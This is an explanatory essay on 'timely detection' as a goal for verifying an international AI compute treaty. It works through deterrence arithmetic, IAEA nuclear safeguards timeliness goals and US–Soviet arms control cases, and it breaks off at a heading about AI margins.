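# Timely Detection as the Goal of AI Treaty Verification

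## What it means to deter cheating by catching it in time

Timely detection is a standard for judging whether states can verify a treaty. An inspection system meets it if it would detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator gains what it sought. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors cannot make cheating impossible, so they try to make it not worth the risk. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same standard could work for a treaty that limits advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as one that caps the computing power a state may put into any one AI system.

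The designers of an AI treaty must decide early whether to try to block violations or to leave cheating possible but make it likely that others will catch a violator before it benefits. The nuclear regime combines both approaches. Exporters refuse to sell certain equipment, and inspectors check what states do with the rest.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. Detection is a correct judgement that a party has violated the agreement. Prevention means making a violation physically or technically impossible. Deterrence means that a state that could cheat decides against it because of the consequences it expects.

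For AI, prevention would rely mostly on hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe licensing schemes that check a computation before it runs, and equipment that disables itself if taken out of its agreed configuration. Such measures would work even on a government that does not fear punishment. But they have to block every route to cheating, and the nuclear record here is discouraging. An international evaluation of the nuclear fuel cycle that ended in 1980 found no easy technical way to keep explosive material out of states' hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, concluded that the remedy was above all stronger inspection (IAEA 1983).

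Detection can deter cheating even when it is uncertain, so it tolerates gaps that prevention does not. The IAEA's model agreement with states lists among its purposes the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". UNIDIR explains that a state that cheats can never be sure whether, or for how long, it will go undetected. General Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban treaty for the US president, thought that deterrence extended well beyond the cases monitors could be confident of detecting, to those where "a potential evader lacks certainty about the likelihood of discovery" (quoted by Ola Dahlman in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification*, 2010). But UNIDIR concedes that a verification system can do little to stop a party that is willing to bear the consequences of exposure.

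### The timing condition

An alarm that comes too late deters nobody. What has to hold is this:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time for cheating to pay off

The right-hand side is, roughly, the response window, meaning the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response no longer undoes its gain. (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of an AI pause around this quantity.)

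Suppose inspectors take three months to notice a hidden facility. Governments then need two months to agree on what inspectors have found and how to respond, and their measures take another month to work. If the violation would not benefit the cheater until month 12, the response is complete six months early, and detection could take almost nine months and still be timely.

If the violation instead pays off at month 4, detecting it in three months, which was ample for the slower violation, is no longer fast enough. The alarm still goes off at month 3, but the cheater succeeds while the governments are in talks. Even an instant decision would come too late, because detection takes three months and action takes another. If deciding and acting still take three months together, inspectors would have to notice the facility in less than one month.

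This calculation should use a detection time close to the worst case. If inspectors visit every three months, a violation that starts on a random day goes unnoticed for six weeks on average. But a government planning to cheat would start just after the inspectors left, which would give it nearly three months before the next visit.

Detection time also depends partly on negotiation. Harack and colleagues separate four moments that can be far apart: when a state carries out an activity, when it hands over a sealed record of that activity, when the other side gets to check the record, and when enforcement follows. The checking side wants short gaps, but the inspected side often wants long ones so that its secrets are less sensitive by the time they are seen. If a state agrees to have its computing records opened only after three months, those records cannot reveal a violation any sooner, however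 good the analysis. Designers who accept longer delays therefore have to make up the time by agreeing on responses in advance or by tightening the treaty's limits so that every party starts further from the prohibited capability.

When a state leaves a treaty openly, detection takes no time, because the other states know on the first day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and the IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a government bent on nuclear weapons would prefer some other path, including withdrawal, to secret diversion. In the four-month example, the other states would need only three months to decide and act after an open exit, which leaves a month to spare. Deterring secret cheating is therefore useful even if it only pushes a determined state to cheat openly, since the others then have more time to respond.

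### How likely detection has to be

Timing settles whether a catch would matter. A government weighing whether to cheat also cares how likely the catch is. Set the value of complying at zero. Let G be what the cheater gains if it succeeds, let L be what it loses if others catch it in time, and let p be the chance that they do. Cheating is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which falls below zero when p is greater than G/(G + L). That fraction is the threshold a verification system has to beat.

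With G = 100 and L = 50, the threshold is 100/150, so the chance of timely detection must exceed two in three to deter cheating. At 70%, a would-be cheater expects 30 − 35, a loss of 5, and does better to comply. At 60%, it expects 40 − 30, a gain of 10, and cheats. Deterrence depends on the would-be cheater's own estimate of p, which is one reason to use several overlapping sources of information whose combined power an outsider cannot easily work out.

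The arithmetic assumes a government that weighs gains and losses evenly and can put them on one scale. Real governments do this only roughly, but that has little effect on how the threshold behaves at the extremes. If L stays at 50 and G rises to 1,000, the required chance rises from 67% to about 95%. At G = 10,000 it is 99.5%. As G grows without limit, the threshold approaches certainty, which no inspection system offers.

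Shrinking L also raises the detection chance needed to deter cheating. With G back at 100, a penalty of 10 requires a 91% chance of detection, and a penalty of zero requires certain detection. If the others cannot take back the whole gain, so that a cheater that gets caught still ends up 20 better off than if it had complied, it will cheat at any p, including 100%.

The threshold depends on the ratio of G to L. It is one half when they are equal, and it stays the same if L can be made to grow in proportion to G. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether that is possible. Some people expect advanced AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to override every rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours cooperation over racing, accepts that enforcement would then have to be very strong and might have to react to rather small deviations. The paper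 distinguishes verification, which supplies information about the other side, from enforcement, which changes the payoff from defection.

Ordinary penalties also depend on there being a future in which to impose them. Harack and colleagues explain cooperation between rivals with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating once but loses if the other side retaliates in later rounds. Cooperation is easier to sustain, even among fairly impatient players, when the parties meet more often and can spot a defection faster. This mechanism would fail if cheating gave one side a decisive advantage, since the winner need not care about later rounds. When the gain from cheating is modest, L is mostly the loss of future cooperation, which the other parties can impose with little effort. If the gain would end the rivalry, they would have to impose L before the cheater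 obtained it.

A would-be cheater also can't determine L from the treaty text. The IAEA noted that states are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would apply, and it judged that collective sanctions, such as those against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968, had not been very effective. It expected the reactions of individual governments to matter more, and to vary with the offender's geopolitical position. A powerful state that depends little on others could reasonably assume that L is small.

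### Four links

For the threshold, a violation counts as caught in time only if it leaves a trace that somebody detects, decision-makers believe the finding, someone responds, and the response undoes the gain. If any of these fails, the cheater collects G much as if nobody had been watching, so p has to be the chance that all four happen. If each is 90% likely and the four are independent, the chance of all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just short of the two-thirds threshold in the example above, so a system can be good at every step and still not deter cheating.

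Some technologies leave clearer traces than others. Armies crossing a border leave no doubt about who has attacked, whereas the source of a cyberattack is often obscure. Harack and colleagues give this as one reason why wars between states are rare and cyberattacks constant. Large AI facilities are relatively visible because they draw power, give off heat and need imported hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to look for such signs, each with a way to hide them, such as putting a data centre underground or next to a power plant. It concludes that no single method is foolproof and that inspectors would have to combine several.

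Turning a trace into an accepted finding can take longer than detecting the trace. At plants in Japan and Europe that handle plutonium in bulk, inspectors' accounts have shown discrepancies that stayed unresolved for years or even decades. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* attributes this to the IAEA's reluctance to treat an unexplained discrepancy as a violation. The reluctance is understandable because measuring bulk material is inexact and a false accusation does harm. But it has stretched the "time to decide" in the timing condition from two months to ten years, so ambiguous evidence weakens deterrence even when it arrives early.

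Dahlman argues in the UNIDIR volume that detection is not enough without clear and assured consequences. The literature on AI treaties has so far covered consequences less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on detecting covert violations and puts enforcement out of scope. Harack and colleagues leave out most forms of enforcement, and Wasil and colleagues list it as future work. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but it means that a finding that states could verify an AI treaty usually covers only the first two of the four links.

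Whether a response can undo a violation depends on what the cheater gained. Other countries can bomb or seal a half-built enrichment plant, but a finished AI model is a file that can be copied. Once copies exist, destroying the computers that produced the model does not remove it, and running a model takes far less equipment than training one. For some AI violations, the time for an effective response may therefore run out when training ends, before the cheater has used the model for anything.

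### Compute, training and software

Developers create modern AI models through training, a long computation in which chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This requires data, algorithms (the training methods) and compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models). Treaty proposals focus on compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and few companies make the advanced ones.

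The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Gan sorts a laboratory's compute into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing a state could do, but not what the state is using the chips for.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could cap the FLOP in a single run, or the number of chips at a site or in a country. Because chips differ in speed, negotiators would probably count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

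An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and somewhat longer in practice, while twenty thousand would need half as long. Over a wide range, a state can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, so a limit on how many chips it can hide also sets a minimum on how long its cheating takes. The chips don't have to be in one place. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can spread a large run across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

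Software is harder to monitor. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, and these improvements need no new chips, produce no heat, don't pass through customs, and can be shared in a few pages of text. Suppose they halve the compute a given model needs every year. In the earlier example, the violation succeeds at month 12 and the response takes six months. If those 12 months are all computing time, a violation begun one year after signature would finish at month 6 on the same hidden chips, just as the response does, so the timing condition would no longer hold. One begun a year later would finish at month 3.

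*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends updating compute thresholds as algorithms improve, so that the treaty still covers dangerous runs. But lowering a threshold brings more ordinary computing under inspection, and smaller runs are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

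## IAEA safeguards: how much material, how soon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to open all their civilian nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors, under a system the IAEA calls "safeguards". In 1970 a committee of IAEA member states drafted the standard safeguards agreement, still known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the technical objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for explosives or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show where missing plutonium went.

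The idea of early warning is older than the treaty. The Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, a US proposal of 1945–46, would have put the most sensitive nuclear plants under international operation and asked for "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was preparing for atomic war. States never agreed to international ownership, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, got the narrower job of checking what governments did with their own material. Jon Jennekens, who headed safeguards at the IAEA, recalled in 1988 that governments disagreed from the outset about what the checking was for. Some wanted inspectors to detect and deter diversion, while others wanted them to confirm that states were keeping their word. That debate was part of the reason the first inspection did not take place until 1962. The committee of 1970 tried to balance the two aims in its text, though participants later gave differing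 accounts of what it had intended.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

Paragraph 28 contains no numbers. The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, spent several years working out four figures: how much material matters, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group submitted them in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines. In 1983 it acknowledged that the figures could not be deduced from physics alone, because choosing them was partly a matter of policy.

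A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs and most reactors use) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Below 20%, a state would have to enrich the uranium further, and the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture.

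Some critics think the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), a paper for a Nonproliferation Policy Education Center conference, cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation. By those estimates, a state with little technical skill needs about 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb and a highly skilled one needs about 3 kg, while a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg. The Council had proposed cutting the IAEA's figures by a factor of about eight.

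To set how soon it should detect a diversion, the IAEA starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built every facility it needs, practised on dummy material, and made and tested all the non-nuclear components. The conversion time does not include moving the material to the workshop or assembling the weapon.

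| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (2022 glossary) | Timeliness goal (2001 glossary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same as oxide, mixed fuel or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

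The making of the Hiroshima bomb gives some support to the shortest of these estimates. Cochran reconstructed the last weeks of work on the bomb from Oak Ridge's records of enriched uranium production. Allowing two days for transport, he found that Los Alamos must have made the final uranium components in nine days or less.

The last column of the table gives the timeliness goals, the longest the IAEA will let a sudden diversion go unnoticed. The advisory group recommended that detection times be of the same order of magnitude as conversion times, which the IAEA took to mean a factor of between one and three. At a factor of three, a conversion time of ten days gives a goal of one month. In 1983 the IAEA was still aiming for two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but Cochran quotes a goal of one month from the 2001 edition of the glossary, which has no legal status according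 to the IAEA (2002). Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, nevertheless describes the goals as essentially unchanged for forty years. He helped write the IAEA's inspection criteria, so the two to three weeks may have been a working target for particular plants.

### Detection probability and the inspection calendar

In 1983 the IAEA aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. A state is deterred if the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L), where G is its gain from cheating and L is its loss from being caught. A 90% chance therefore deters a state if G is less than nine times L, and a 95% chance does so if G is less than nineteen times L, provided that detection comes in time and somebody acts on it.

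Inspectors can reach such figures by measuring only a sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty eight of them. If inspectors open 50 cans at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and opening 62 raises the chance to 95%. The inspectors' workload depends heavily on the significant quantity. If 1 kg were enough for a bomb, the state would need to empty only one can, and inspectors would have to open 190 of the 200 for the same 95% chance.

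A cleverer state might take 40 g from every can, leaving none empty. Inspectors would then have to weigh and analyse the contents accurately enough to notice that 4% is missing. That is feasible with cans in a store, but much harder in a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. At such plants the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when the operator compares its records with the plutonium physically present. Cochran's example is a pilot-scale plant, a tenth the size of some commercial plants, that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year containing around 800 kg of plutonium. Measurement error alone therefore produces an uncertainty of about 8 kg a year, which is one significant quantity. To keep false alarms below 5%, the IAEA would have to disregard any annual shortfall smaller than about 13 kg, and a thief would have to take about 26 kg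 before the chance of detection reached 95%.

These figures cover only material accounting. Cameras, seals and resident inspectors raise the chance of detection, but in 1983 the IAEA could not calculate by how much, so it could not estimate the overall probability of detection at any plant that used them alongside accounting.

The IAEA bases how often it inspects on the timeliness goals, within the limits of what plant operators will accept. For a full physical inventory, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure everything. This often takes longer than the seven to ten days in which a state could convert the metal, so a plant that did it every ten days would produce nothing. The IAEA thought four full inventories a year was the practical maximum and found most operators reluctant to accept more than one or two. It requires at least one a year, which is enough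 for low-enriched and natural uranium because their timeliness goal is one year.

All other material needs interim checks between annual inventories. The annual inventory is mainly meant to catch a state that removes small amounts over many months, and the interim checks are meant to catch one that takes a bomb's worth at once. Used fuel in a pond is easy to watch. Sealed cameras photograph it at short intervals, and an inspector who reviews the images every two or three months can meet the three-month goal. Plutonium moving through a working plant requires frequent partial inventories, and some larger plants also need inspectors on site at all times.

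The IAEA has not always kept to this schedule. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, cites the agency's report for 2000. That year, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the facilities holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including in used fuel, and partly met them at another 7%. Partly meeting them could mean that inspectors had skipped nearly three in ten scheduled intervals. By its report for 2015, the IAEA had stopped publishing how often it met its goals. Cochran adds that limited budgets and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

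### When a month is too long

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide, which has a conversion time of one to three weeks and a timeliness goal of one month. Inspectors check the plant on day 0 and find nothing missing. On day 1 the government removes 8 kg and sends it to a hidden workshop, which finishes the metal parts between day 8 and day 22. The inspectors return around day 30 and discover the loss. They have met the timeliness goal, but the state has already had its bomb components for one to three weeks.

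More frequent visits would help only a little. Inspectors who came every week would discover the loss by day 7, leaving about two weeks on the slow estimate and one day on the fast estimate. In that time, the IAEA's staff would have to rule out an accounting mistake and write a report, its Board of Governors would have to consider the report and refer it to the UN Security Council, and the Council would have to agree on a response that took effect.

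Cochran's main criticism is that the one-month goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than any cautious estimate of the conversion time, so detection can come too late even when the system works as planned. Shortening the goal to match the conversion time would not solve the problem, because diplomacy needs longer than that. He extends the argument to used fuel. A state that already runs a declared reprocessing plant could divert separated plutonium within the plant's measurement error, so he thinks its used fuel should be assigned the conversion time of plutonium compounds, which is weeks at most. A state without such a plant could secretly build a crude one. He cites an Oak Ridge study which estimated that this plant could be running four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later.

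The IAEA's defence rests on the limited purpose it had claimed for safeguards. It cannot physically stop a state from breaking its agreement, and in 1983 it described the main merit of safeguards as drawing attention to risky situations so that governments could act. It also thought a state was unlikely to take a bomb's worth of material suddenly, since the government would know that the next inventory would expose it and could legally leave the treaty instead. The conversion times assume that the state has already finished all the preparation that doesn't involve handling plutonium. Building the workshop, casting the dummy parts and testing the explosives takes far longer than three weeks and gives intelligence services and inspectors other chances to notice.

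The strength of this defence depends on the material. It is fairly strong for low-enriched uranium, because a state also needs an enrichment plant. Cochran's Oak Ridge example supports a similar defence for used fuel, since construction would take four to six months, longer than the three-month detection goal, but this helps only if someone is watching for the construction. With separated plutonium, the state needs only a small metal workshop, and the one-month goal gives no useful warning by itself. Warning would have to come from outside the plant, but in 1983 IAEA inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities and no access to national intelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal Plan had avoided this difficulty by keeping such plants out of national hands.

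Larrimore's own account of the purpose makes the problem harder to dismiss. He writes that the principal goal should be early warning to the Board of Governors, so that governments have time to prevent a diversion or a breakout. If that is the standard, then pointing out that safeguards never promised prevention does not answer Cochran. He complains that the warning arrives too late for anyone else to prevent anything. (Iran's enrichment programme later made the length of that warning a matter of negotiation.)

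### Deterrence or assurance

By the late 1980s, the disagreement about what safeguards were for had become an argument about priorities, intensified by a budget that had not grown in real terms for years. Many member states said the IAEA was overemphasizing detection and deterrence, and preferred to stress assurance, meaning evidence that lets a government show others it is keeping its promises.

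They based their case on paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, which has the state keep accounts of its nuclear material and the IAEA verify them. On this reading, inspectors are like a company's external auditors, who confirm after the fact that the books are right. Some governments also resented how the IAEA planned inspections, with analysts imagining how a given state might cheat, including through hidden plants or a secret pact with another state. Supporters replied that a check proves nothing if it assumes the state is honest.

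Jennekens favoured assurance. He argued that if inspectors verify independently and rigorously that nothing is missing, this also provides whatever deterrence the system needs, at no extra cost and with less offence to the inspected states. He also warned against relying too heavily on a state's own accounts. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) reported that experts still disagreed about how to define timeliness and whether to put effort into detecting losses faster or detecting smaller ones.

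His by-product argument holds for the amount of material, because the measurements that reassure the neighbours also threaten a would-be thief with detection, but it does not hold for timing. An auditor who comes every December can give complete assurance about the past year, yet a government that needs three weeks to make a weapon could finish between visits. In practice, the IAEA worked more like this auditor. Heinonen notes that when it evaluated its own performance, it gave the quantity goal more weight than the timeliness goal, because quantity mattered more for concluding that no material had gone missing.

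Withholding assurance can also put pressure on a government. The model agreement lets the IAEA report that it is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, and the Board may impose sanctions on that basis alone. A state that turns inspectors away can therefore be penalized without proof of diversion. By 1983 the IAEA had made two such reports, both about agreements outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had resolved both cases. The current glossary lists both deterrence and assurance as purposes of safeguards. It describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though likely to rise with the IAEA's ability to detect, and assurance as credible rather than absolute.

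### From single plants to whole states

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme at sites it had never declared. The monthly and yearly checks did not cover such a programme, because they applied to declared material in declared plants. Over the following years the IAEA changed its approach so much that Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe a change in its "verification philosophy". In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where a state has accepted the protocol and inspectors find no sign of hidden activity, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

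The state-level concept, a term the IAEA introduced in its report for 2004, grew out of this. Under its older inspection criteria, the IAEA assumed that every state could convert diverted material, regardless of what was known about that state. Under the state-level concept, analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a particular state could obtain one significant quantity as metal. For example, a state could secretly reprocess declared used fuel at a declared plant, then convert the product at a hidden site. The analysts then set targets for each route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. They assess what a state could do and deliberately do not judge what it intends.

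The IAEA changed its definition of detection time along with this. The 2001 definition was the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 definition is the time available to detect a step on one of these routes, for instance the time from the diversion to the end of the route. Detecting a hidden workshop before any plutonium leaves the plant now counts, and for separated plutonium that is the only kind of detection likely to come early enough.

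The change also made some checks less frequent. In states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA lengthened its detection goal for used fuel at reactors from three months to a year, assuming it would probably notice secret preparations for reprocessing. This lets inspectors spend the saved effort where it matters more, but if the assumption is wrong, a state with a hidden plant has up to a year to complete a conversion that takes one to three months.

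Larrimore lists questions the IAEA had left open when it began to apply the concept. Inspectors can judge how serious the loss of a fuel assembly is by dividing its known weight by the significant quantity. Secret activities had no comparable agreed unit, so it was unclear how often inspectors should look for them, or whether the IAEA had the legal basis to set a deadline for finding them. Larrimore also observes that the older criteria suited states that wanted to comply, but were not enough for the five where evidence of violations emerged: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa, Libya and Iran. This is a serious weakness in a deterrent, because states that want to comply are the ones that least need deterring.

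### Why the numbers could hold still

For declared material, though, the scheme has worked well enough to run for half a century, largely because of the properties of the material. The IAEA noted in 1983 that nuclear material, unlike poison gas or bacteria, is easy to detect and measure accurately, and that in the early years it was scarce and confined to a few countries. Much of it also comes in large, identifiable pieces. A fuel assembly from an ordinary power reactor contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors who can count every assembly will notice a loss smaller than a bomb's worth. The 8 kg figure is disputed, but with a lower one inspectors would use the same method and open more cans.

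Conversion times have also been fairly stable. The nine days it took in 1945 fall within the seven to ten days that the IAEA adopted in the 1970s and still uses. Cochran says that one standard way of reducing plutonium compounds to metal has barely changed. The estimate for low-enriched uranium has changed the most, from about a year in 1983 to between three and twelve months now. If the conversion time for plutonium had halved every year, as the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability might, monthly inspections would have had to become weekly after about two years.

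## US–Soviet arms control: catching the violations that matter

IAEA inspectors mostly deal with states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, so one bomb's worth of missing plutonium is serious. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of weapons. When they negotiated limits, each government had to decide how much undetected cheating it could tolerate.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell underground tests from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors seven times a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits. Daley (2026) uses the dispute in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, to introduce the problems of verifying limits on AI. He writes that both numbers were political judgements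 about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

A hypothetical example shows why seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose 30 tremors a year on Soviet territory remain ambiguous, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one is a secret test, three visits have a 10% chance of finding it and seven have a 23% chance. But weapon designers may need several tests to learn anything useful. If they need five, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is 43% with three visits and 76% with seven. By the earlier formula, a state that would gain twice as much from cheating as it would lose by exposure cheats unless the chance of detection exceeds 67%, so seven visits would deter it but three would not. If exposure would cost the state twice what it could gain, the threshold falls to 33% and three visits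 are enough. To judge whether three visits were too few, an American negotiator therefore had to estimate how many tests Soviet designers needed and how much Moscow feared exposure.

Even the technical inputs were disputed. A state can muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without being detected. Moscow had its own reason to keep the number of inspections low, since each one was also an opportunity to spy.

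The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, not only about whether to allow three or seven inspections. They never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors on the ground.

### After detection

Two years before that dispute, the strategist Fred Iklé had complained that the debate was all about finding violations and that hardly anyone was asking what would happen next. He made this case in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and then in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". He argued that a government will cheat even when inspectors are very likely to catch it, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

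*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the possible reactions to a detected violation that Iklé considered. He expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. Sanctions might work on a cautious violator but would be hard to keep up. The injured country could also restore the military position it would have had without the treaty, for instance by resuming its own tests. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, and summed up the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier formula, restoration sets the penalty L at zero, so only certain detection deters.

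Iklé concluded that the injured country had to be visibly ready to build up its forces beyond what it would have had without the treaty. That would mean accepting higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race. He doubted that democracies would do it. A government that has based its policy on good relations with the other side has reasons to explain a violation away, and Iklé expected some leaders to value those long-term policies more than responding to a violation that had already happened.

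Later experience gave him some support. In 1972 the superpowers set up a joint commission to discuss compliance, and Roberts quotes a hawkish US defence secretary who called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* later found that the United States had also kept quiet about some countries' efforts to get nuclear weapons when publicity would have weakened the rules, either by revealing how common cheating was or by making the cheater look more threatening to its neighbours. Keeping quiet may have been sensible, but it makes it harder for the next would-be cheater to see that detection leads to a penalty.

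A radar in Siberia tested Iklé's argument more directly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles, so it allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outward. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border and not facing outward. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that when the treaty was signed, such a violation had seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. The Soviet Union went ahead anyway, expecting that it could accept the US response.

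Moscow misjudged Washington. Two US administrations insisted that the radar be destroyed, and in September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed. This is the only one of the study's four cases that ended peacefully, and the only purely bilateral one. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues think the allies would not have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty. They also suspect that Moscow might have resisted longer under a different leader.

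### Effective verification

The United States had time for six years of argument because a half-built radar provided no defense. By the 1980s, US officials' standard for judging treaties left room for this kind of delay. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, which the US government declassified in 2025, had already observed that a treaty needs no verification where the parties trust each other, or where violations would be obvious or would not matter. The agreements with Moscow met neither condition, though some violations clearly mattered less than others.

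Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator advising the Reagan administration, described the standard at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. Verification was effective, he said, if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. By this standard, the treaty could succeed even if smaller violations went undetected.

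In 1989 a US assessment of the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range weapons, divided the task of catching violations that matter into three jobs: collecting information about Soviet forces, judging how much a given amount of cheating would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time. Satellites and inspectors can do only the first. The second requires military planners to estimate how many hidden missiles would change the outcome of a war, and the third depends on budgets, factories and political will. Strength in one can offset weakness in another. For example, a country that can expand its own forces within a year can tolerate slower detection than one that needs five years.

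Large arsenals made the second job easier. Suppose each side may keep 6,000 long-range warheads, the ceiling START eventually set, and American planners expect 2,000 of theirs to survive a surprise attack, mostly on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union hides 20 extra missiles with ten warheads each. Even if those 200 warheads destroyed 200 more American ones, 1,800 would be left to retaliate, and an attack would still be suicidal. To change that, Moscow would have to hide many hundreds of missiles, which would take years to build and give American intelligence many more chances to notice. If the treaty instead limited each side to 200 warheads, the same 20 missiles would double the Soviet arsenal.

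Inspections also made hidden missiles less valuable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) describes two effects of short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, a higher chance of detection and a lower value of evasion to the evader. With missiles, the second effect could arise because crews that avoid moving or testing a missile for fear of an inspection cannot be sure that it will fly.

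This standard left a gap for violations too small to be militarily significant. Roberts points out that during the Cold War such cheating cast doubt on the honesty of Soviet leaders without changing basic assumptions about American security. That makes each case tempting to ignore, and a patient cheater can commit many small violations. The INF Treaty later had a similar problem. The Obama administration accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, and in 2015 was considering economic and military responses, but according to Koch and colleagues it took no public action.

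They conclude that none of the four sets of violations they studied was deterred. They acknowledge that they chose only cases where somebody had cheated, so the sample cannot show how often the fear of being caught prevented cheating. They advise governments to work out the likely violations and the response to each before signing a treaty. But governments are reluctant to say in advance what they would do, as the IAEA had also noticed.

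### What margin would AI have?

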